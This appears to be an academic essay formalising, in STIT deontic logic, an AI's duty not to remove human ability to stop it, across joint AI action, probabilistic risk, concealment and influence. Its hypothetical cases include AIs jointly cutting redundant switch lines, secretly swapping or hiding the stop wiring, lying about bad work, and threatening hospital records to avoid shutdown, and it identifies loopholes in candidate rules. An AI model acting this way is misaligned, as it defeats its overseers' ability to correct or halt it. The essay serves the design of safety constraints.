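An AI can fulfil the duty not to remove human control, ⊗¬[AI]ᵈL, while people still lose control of it, because [AI]ᵈL is true only if a single AI's choice guarantees the loss. People can also lose control when several AIs act at once, when an AI takes a risk, when nobody knows which button works, or when an AI talks them out of pressing it. The operators for these cases come from published work, but the stop switch models and the amended duties are new.

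### Two AIs and two lines

Suppose two lines connect the stop switch to the machine, and either line can carry the signal alone. AI A controls one line and AI B controls the other. At the same moment, each AI either keeps or drops its line. The table shows whether the humans will be able to stop the machine at the next moment.

| | B keeps its line | B drops its line |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its line** | able | able |
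| **A drops its line** | able | unable |

If both AIs drop their lines, L is true. But A's choice leaves open a history on which B keeps its line, so [A]L is false, and [B]L is false for the same reason. Neither AI violates the duty not to remove abilities, but together they guarantee the loss, so [A, B]ᵈL is true.

The redundancy causes the problem. If the signal needed both lines, either AI could guarantee L by itself, so the duty would forbid each of them to drop its line. With ten redundant lines, ten AIs could drop all ten without any AI violating the duty.

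The most direct fix is a duty for the pair, ⊗¬[A, B]ᵈL. It forbids both lines going down, but it doesn't specify what either AI must do. If each expects the other to keep its line up, both may drop theirs.

One could give A a duty with the same content. Whether A fulfils it would depend on B, unless the model satisfies condition D4, under which either all the situations in a choice are ideal or none are. A's choice to drop its line includes a situation in which both lines are down. That situation is not ideal, so under D4 no situation in that choice is. A therefore ought to keep its line, and B ought to keep its own. In this model, A's duty to keep its line is the duty to preserve, ⊗[A]¬L. However, neither AI may then take its line down for repairs, even while the other line works. To allow repairs, people would have to make the AIs take turns, so that only one may drop its line at any moment.

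Group duties can also make bystanders count as responsible, because if A alone guarantees the loss, so does every group that includes A. Streit's *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT* mentions a possible remedy, which is to count only the smallest responsible group. The group may also include people. If an AI skips maintenance and the contractor stays away, together they guarantee the loss. A group duty meant for AIs should therefore cover only groups of AIs.

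### Being able to prevent the loss

Another repair keeps the duty individual but uses a weaker notion of bringing about a loss. Streit compares two such notions. Let R be everyone except A, and let ⟨R⟩φ mean that φ is true on at least one history compatible with R's choices.

- **A could have guaranteed safety**, L ∧ ◇[A]¬L. The loss occurs, and A had a choice that would have ruled it out whatever the others did. Streit traces this notion to Bentzen.
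- **A could have prevented the loss**, L ∧ ⟨R⟩[all]¬L. The loss occurs, but given what everyone else chose, A had a choice that would have ruled it out. This is Sergot's proposal.

When both AIs drop their lines, both formulas are true of each AI.

If all ideal situations lie within the present moment and D4 holds, a duty to keep the first formula false is a familiar duty with one improvement.

1. Whether A can guarantee ¬L is settled, because ◇[A]¬L begins with ◇.
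2. If A can guarantee it, the formula is true exactly where L is true. The duty then amounts to ⊗¬L, which under D4 is equivalent to ⊗[A]¬L.
3. If A cannot guarantee it, the formula is false on every history, and the duty is empty.

The resulting duty to preserve applies only at moments when the AI can meet it. The AI no longer violates the duty merely because a vandal might smash the switch, but it can still escape the duty by selling the spare battery beforehand.

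Streit adapts a case of Sergot's in which one of the two notions applies without the other. Alice and Bob can each carry a vase outside, where rain would ruin it. Alice carries it out, Bob does not, and it rains. Alice didn't guarantee the damage, since it might not have rained. She couldn't have guaranteed the vase's safety either, since Bob might have carried it out. But given that Bob left the vase alone, she could have prevented the damage by leaving it alone too. An AI that uncovers an outdoor stop switch is in Alice's position if rain then ruins the switch and another AI could have uncovered it but didn't.

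Sergot's notion has its own difficulty. His earlier paper, *The logic of unwitting collective agency* (2008), describes a table with a vase on it and an agent at each end. If one agent lifts its end and the other does not, the table tilts, and the vase falls and breaks. Sergot asks whether the agent who lifted is responsible, the one who didn't, both together, or neither. Suppose the vase is replaced with a stop switch, and A lifts its end.

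| | Both AIs drop their lines | A uncovers the switch and it rains | A lifts its end and the switch falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guarantees the loss, [A]ᵈL | false | false | false |
| A and B guarantee it, [A, B]ᵈL | true | false | true |
| A could have guaranteed safety | true | false | false |
| A could have prevented the loss | true | true | true |

Sergot's notion covers all three cases. But in the table case, A can't be certain of meeting a duty based on it. If A lifts, B might not, and if A doesn't lift, B might. Either way, the switch might fall, and if it does, A could have prevented that by doing what B did. A group duty fits this case better, because A and B can agree beforehand to leave the table alone.

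Sergot's notion also cannot replace [AI]ᵈL. If the signal needs both lines and both AIs drop theirs, each AI's choice was enough to guarantee the loss, but neither could have prevented it given the other's choice. A rule that uses Sergot's notion should therefore forbid guaranteeing the loss as well as failing to prevent it.

### Making the loss likely

All these notions fail when the AI could only have made the loss less likely. In another of Streit's cases, Alice and Bob have to shoot an innocent person, and each can secretly load a blank. One bullet might kill the victim, and two certainly will. Both load bullets, and the victim dies. Alice alone did not guarantee the death, because Bob might have loaded a blank and her bullet might not have killed. She also could not have been sure to prevent it, because Bob's bullet might have been enough. The same is true of Bob, so neither is individually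 responsible under any of the formulas. Streit suggests that people are responsible for an outcome if they could have made it less likely.

Suppose an AI can leave a stop switch alone or install an untested update. The switch has a 0.1% chance of failing by the next moment if the AI leaves it alone, and a 99% chance if it installs the update. Neither option guarantees L, and neither guarantees ¬L. The duty not to remove permits both options, and both violate the duty to preserve.

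Probabilistic STIT can distinguish the two options. Streit gives every possible outcome a positive weight. The chance of L given a choice is the total weight of the choice's outcomes where L is true, divided by the total weight of all its outcomes. If the update has two outcomes, a failure with weight 99 and a success with weight 1, the chance of L is 99/100. Let [AI:t]L mean that the AI's choice gives L a chance of at least t. Since every outcome has a positive weight, a chance of 1 is a guarantee, so [AI:1]L is equivalent to [AI]L.

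Broersen's *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic STIT Logic* instead uses subjective probabilities, which represent an agent's beliefs about what others are choosing at the same moment. If a safety rule uses the AI's own beliefs, an AI that wrongly thinks the update is safe complies with the rule by installing it. If the rule uses objective probabilities, the AI can violate it without having any way to know. A compromise would be to use estimates from a model that people have checked and the AI cannot alter.

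#### Choosing a threshold

The simplest probabilistic duty is ⊗¬[AI:t]L for some fixed t. With t at 5%, it forbids the update and permits leaving the switch alone. An AI that installs the update violates the duty even if the switch survives. This seems right for a rule about choices, whereas Streit's definitions of responsibility require the outcome to occur.

A fixed threshold can be too low or too high. If the threshold is one in a million, even leaving the switch alone is a violation, because that carries a risk of one in a thousand. If it is 1%, an AI may take a 0.9% risk at every moment, and if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss over 100 moments is about 60%. Once the loss is settled, its chance is 1 whatever the AI does, so the AI violates the duty at every threshold.

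Comparing options avoids the first and last of these problems. A rule could forbid a choice only if it makes L more likely than the AI's safest option does by more than a set margin. If the safest option is to leave the switch alone, which carries a risk of 0.1%, a margin of one percentage point allows the AI to take a risk of up to 1.1%. An AI with finitely many options can always comply by choosing the safest one.

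With a margin of zero, the rule would follow Streit's principle exactly, but it would be far too broad. The AI would have to choose the safest option at every moment, even if that meant guarding the switch and never doing its task. Any positive margin lets small risks accumulate, so the rule would also need a limit on the total risk over, say, a year.

The margin cannot replace the duty not to remove. If a fire has a 99.5% chance of destroying the switch, cutting the wire raises the chance of loss by only half a percentage point, so the margin permits it. The margin cannot replace a duty for the group either. In the example with two lines, suppose each AI thinks the other has a 0.5% chance of dropping its line. The margin then permits each AI to drop its own, and if both do, the loss is certain.

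Broersen's definition of an *attempt* uses no threshold. An agent attempts to bring something about if it makes the choice with the highest chance of success. So if three updates would disable the switch with probabilities of 98%, 99% and 99.5%, only installing the third counts as an attempt, even though the other two are almost as likely to disable it. The belief-based ought of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen needs no threshold either, but it can require a confident AI to disable its switch.

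### Not knowing which button works

An AI can also leave the stop mechanism intact but hide how it works. People then have an ability they don't know how to use, like the player with the face-down cards. In the terms of *Doing Without Action Types* (Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, 2020), they have the *causal* ability but lack the *epistemic* one.

Suppose the humans have a red button and a blue button. One stops the AI, and pressing the other locks both. At m₀ the AI can connect the red button and leave the wiring in view, or connect either button and cover the wiring. The humans always have a button that guarantees a stop, so L is false on every history, and even an AI that covers the wiring fulfils the duty to preserve.

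Let K_Hφ mean that the humans know φ, that is, φ is true in every situation they cannot distinguish from the actual one. We can add knowledge to the formula for ability in two obvious ways.

| AI's choice at m₀ | ◇[H]Xs at the next moment | K_H◇[H]Xs | ◇K_H[H]Xs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the wiring in view | true | true | true |
| Covers it, red button connected | true | true | false |
| Covers it, blue button connected | true | true | false |

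K_H◇[H]Xs means that the humans know that one of their choices stops the AI, and they still know this when the wiring is covered. ◇K_H[H]Xs means that they have a choice that they would know stops the AI. They lose this ability when the wiring is covered.

#### Whether the logic needs action types

John Horty and Eric Pacuit argued in 2017 that neither formula expresses epistemic ability. Duijf and colleagues explain the argument with two versions of a coin game. One player lays a coin on the table and another bets on which side is up. The second player can see the coin in one version but not in the other. She has the epistemic ability to win only when she can see the coin, but in Horty and Pacuit's models each formula has the same truth values in both versions.

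These models treat ignorance as a relation between moments. A player who can't tell any of the histories through a moment apart doesn't know which bet she is placing, even while she places it, so she never knows that her bet guarantees a win.

Horty and Pacuit solved this by adding *action types*, such as "bet heads", which an agent can perform at different moments. An agent has the epistemic ability to achieve φ if some available action type guarantees φ at every moment the agent cannot distinguish from the present one. This definition makes sense only if the same types are available at all those moments.

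Duijf and colleagues do without the types by assuming that agents know what they are doing. They connect two situations only if the agent cannot distinguish the moments and performs the same type of action in both. They prove that ◇K_i[i]φ is then true in the same cases as Horty and Pacuit's operator, as long as φ contains no knowledge operator. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* gives the same formula for epistemic ability.

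The table above follows this approach. When the wiring is covered, pressing red looks the same to the humans whether the red or the blue button is connected. The formula does not need names for actions, but whoever builds the model still has to decide which actions look the same.

#### Concealment as removal

The loss can now be restated as

Lᴷ = X¬◇K_H[H]Xs,

which says that at the next moment the humans will have no choice that they would know stops the AI. An AI that covers the wiring guarantees Lᴷ, and an AI that leaves it in view does not. Covering the wiring therefore violates ⊗¬[AI]ᵈLᴷ.

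People cannot know that a choice stops the AI unless the choice does stop it, so L implies Lᴷ. But the new duty doesn't imply the old one. Suppose nobody knows how to stop the AI and nobody could find out by the next moment. Lᴷ is then settled, so the AI does not deliberately see to Lᴷ, even if it cuts the wire. A rule would therefore need both duties.

More surprisingly, the duty can fail to rule out a perfect deception. Suppose the buttons carry labels, and the AI can leave the wiring alone or swap the two connections without leaving a trace. If it leaves the wiring alone, pressing the button marked "stop" works, but the humans don't *know* that it works because they can't tell whether the AI has swapped the connections. They therefore lack the epistemic ability on every history. This makes Lᴷ settled, so the AI does not violate the duty by swapping the connections.

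A seal that breaks when someone opens the casing would solve the problem, because an intact seal would tell people that the label is accurate. Without a seal, one could weaken knowledge to correct belief:

Lᴮ = X¬◇(B_H[H]Xs ∧ [H]Xs),

where B_H means "the humans believe that". If the humans trust the labels, they have a correct belief when the AI leaves the wiring alone and a false one when it swaps the connections. Swapping them is now a violation. So is covering the wiring, as long as people then have no belief about which button works. The drawback is that a lucky guess counts as an ability.

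Both versions can make the duty too broad. If nobody has read the manual and only the AI could explain it in time, the AI guarantees Lᴷ by staying silent. It then has a duty to teach, unless the rule uses a narrower baseline for removal. A useful software update that moves the stop button to another menu also counts as removal until someone learns where it is.

In other respects, the duty is too narrow. In this logic, people know whatever their information implies. If they know every line of a 10,000-page wiring specification, they count as knowing which button works, even if it would take them a month to figure out. An AI could therefore hide the answer in a mass of accurate documentation without violating the duty.

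Someone also has to define what it means for humanity to know something. If the group knows whatever its members could work out by pooling their information, then humanity counts as knowing a procedure even when the only person who knows it is an engineer on holiday. Requiring the operators on duty to know the procedure would be safer but harder to satisfy, since they could forget it or change shifts.

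#### What the AI itself knows

Knowledge also affects whether the AI can comply. The proof that an AI can always meet the duty not to remove human abilities concerns only causal ability. Suppose that after a power failure the AI can restore power to only one of two unmarked sockets, one of which feeds the stop switch. One of its choices fulfils the duty, but the AI doesn't know which.

In *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018) discuss a version of the hidden coin puzzle in which the agent cannot decline to bet. The agent knows that it objectively ought to win but cannot knowingly win. The subjective ought avoids this result, because if the agent subjectively ought to see to φ, then it can *knowingly* see to φ.

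One could similarly restrict the duty to knowing removal, ⊗¬K_AI[AI]ᵈL, which would excuse the AI with the two sockets. But this would also excuse an AI that avoids finding out what the sockets do. Duijf and colleagues, following Broersen, note that people do far more unknowingly than knowingly, since even sending an email has many effects the sender doesn't know about. The unrestricted duty seems safer for a powerful AI, and people can consider what the AI knew when they decide how to respond to a violation.

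### Changing what humans choose

Suppose everyone knows which button stops the AI, and the button works. The AI does its task badly but reports that all is well, so nobody presses the button. The humans can still stop the AI and know how to, but they are wrong about *whether* to stop it. Neither L nor Lᴷ covers this mistake.

Since no agent can guarantee what another will deliberately do next, Lorini and Sartor (2014), in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, define influence in terms of what people would prefer to do. At every moment, their models mark at least one of an agent's choices as *rational*, meaning that it fits the agent's preferences. Agent i influences agent j to bring about φ if i's choice guarantees that, at the next moment, j will deliberately see to φ if j chooses rationally:

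[i]X(j's choice is rational → [j]ᵈφ).

In their example, an apple, a banana and a pear lie on a table. The second agent prefers apples to bananas and bananas to pears. If the first agent eats the apple, the second can still take either remaining fruit, but only the banana is a rational choice. The first agent has therefore influenced the second to eat the banana. *Strong* influence also requires that the second agent, choosing rationally, might not have eaten the banana if the first agent had acted differently.

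Lorini and Sartor are concerned with influence that adds or removes options, or changes their payoffs through rewards and threats. A false report does neither, but their models can still represent its influence. Because the models don't derive rational choices from preferences over outcomes, a modeller can mark "do not press" as the humans' rational choice after a false report, given what they then believe.

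#### Why a ban on influence forbids good work

When φ is X¬s, the AI influences the humans to let it run. Suppose the AI has four options and the humans respond rationally to each.

| What the AI does | Can the humans stop it? | What they prefer to do | Strong influence to let it run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works well and says so | yes | let it run | yes |
| Works badly and claims to work well | yes | let it run | yes |
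| Works badly and threatens to erase hospital records if stopped | yes | let it run | yes |
| Works badly and says so | yes | stop it | no |

A duty not to exert strong influence would forbid the lie and the threat, but it would also forbid doing good work and reporting it honestly. The AI could comply only by working badly and admitting it. Treating influence as a kind of lost ability would have the same result. If L were true whenever stopping the AI is not a rational choice for the humans, an AI that did useful work would count as removing their ability to stop it.

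Broersen's notion of an attempt does not help either. An AI may maximise the chance that people let it run just by doing its task as well as it can. Under his definition, it is then attempting to keep itself running, whatever its purpose.

Lorini and Sartor suggest combining their logic with a deontic logic to separate permissible from impermissible influence. For a stop switch, this requires a duty about the *means* of influence, separate from the duty not to remove people's ability to stop the AI. Both duties are needed, because an AI can lie to people so that they let it run while leaving that ability intact, and an AI that has cut the switch's wire no longer influences anyone to let it run. The latter follows from Lorini and Sartor's proof that one agent influences another to bring about φ only if φ could still turn out false afterwards. Once the wire is cut, the AI will keep running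 whatever people choose. Soares and colleagues also separate the two duties in their list of requirements.

One candidate is a duty of honesty, ⊗¬[AI]ᵈf, where f means that the AI gives people false information about itself. This duty forbids the false report and permits the honest one, whether or not either changes anyone's decision. Checking for false reports is easier than checking for influence, because nobody has to work out what people would otherwise have preferred. But the duty also forbids harmless errors, and an AI that can't verify its own reports may be unable to comply knowingly. Restricting the duty to false reports that strongly influence people to let the AI run would excuse many of these errors, but it would again require predicting what people would do.

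Requiring honesty does not rule out the threat to the hospital, because the AI may sincerely intend to carry it out. A ban on threats needs a baseline to distinguish making a shutdown harmful from warning people that it already would be. Requiring honesty also allows selective truth, such as reporting nine successes and leaving out one failure. Requiring the AI to report everything relevant would prevent this, but someone would have to decide what is relevant, and the AI could still hide the failure by reporting too much.
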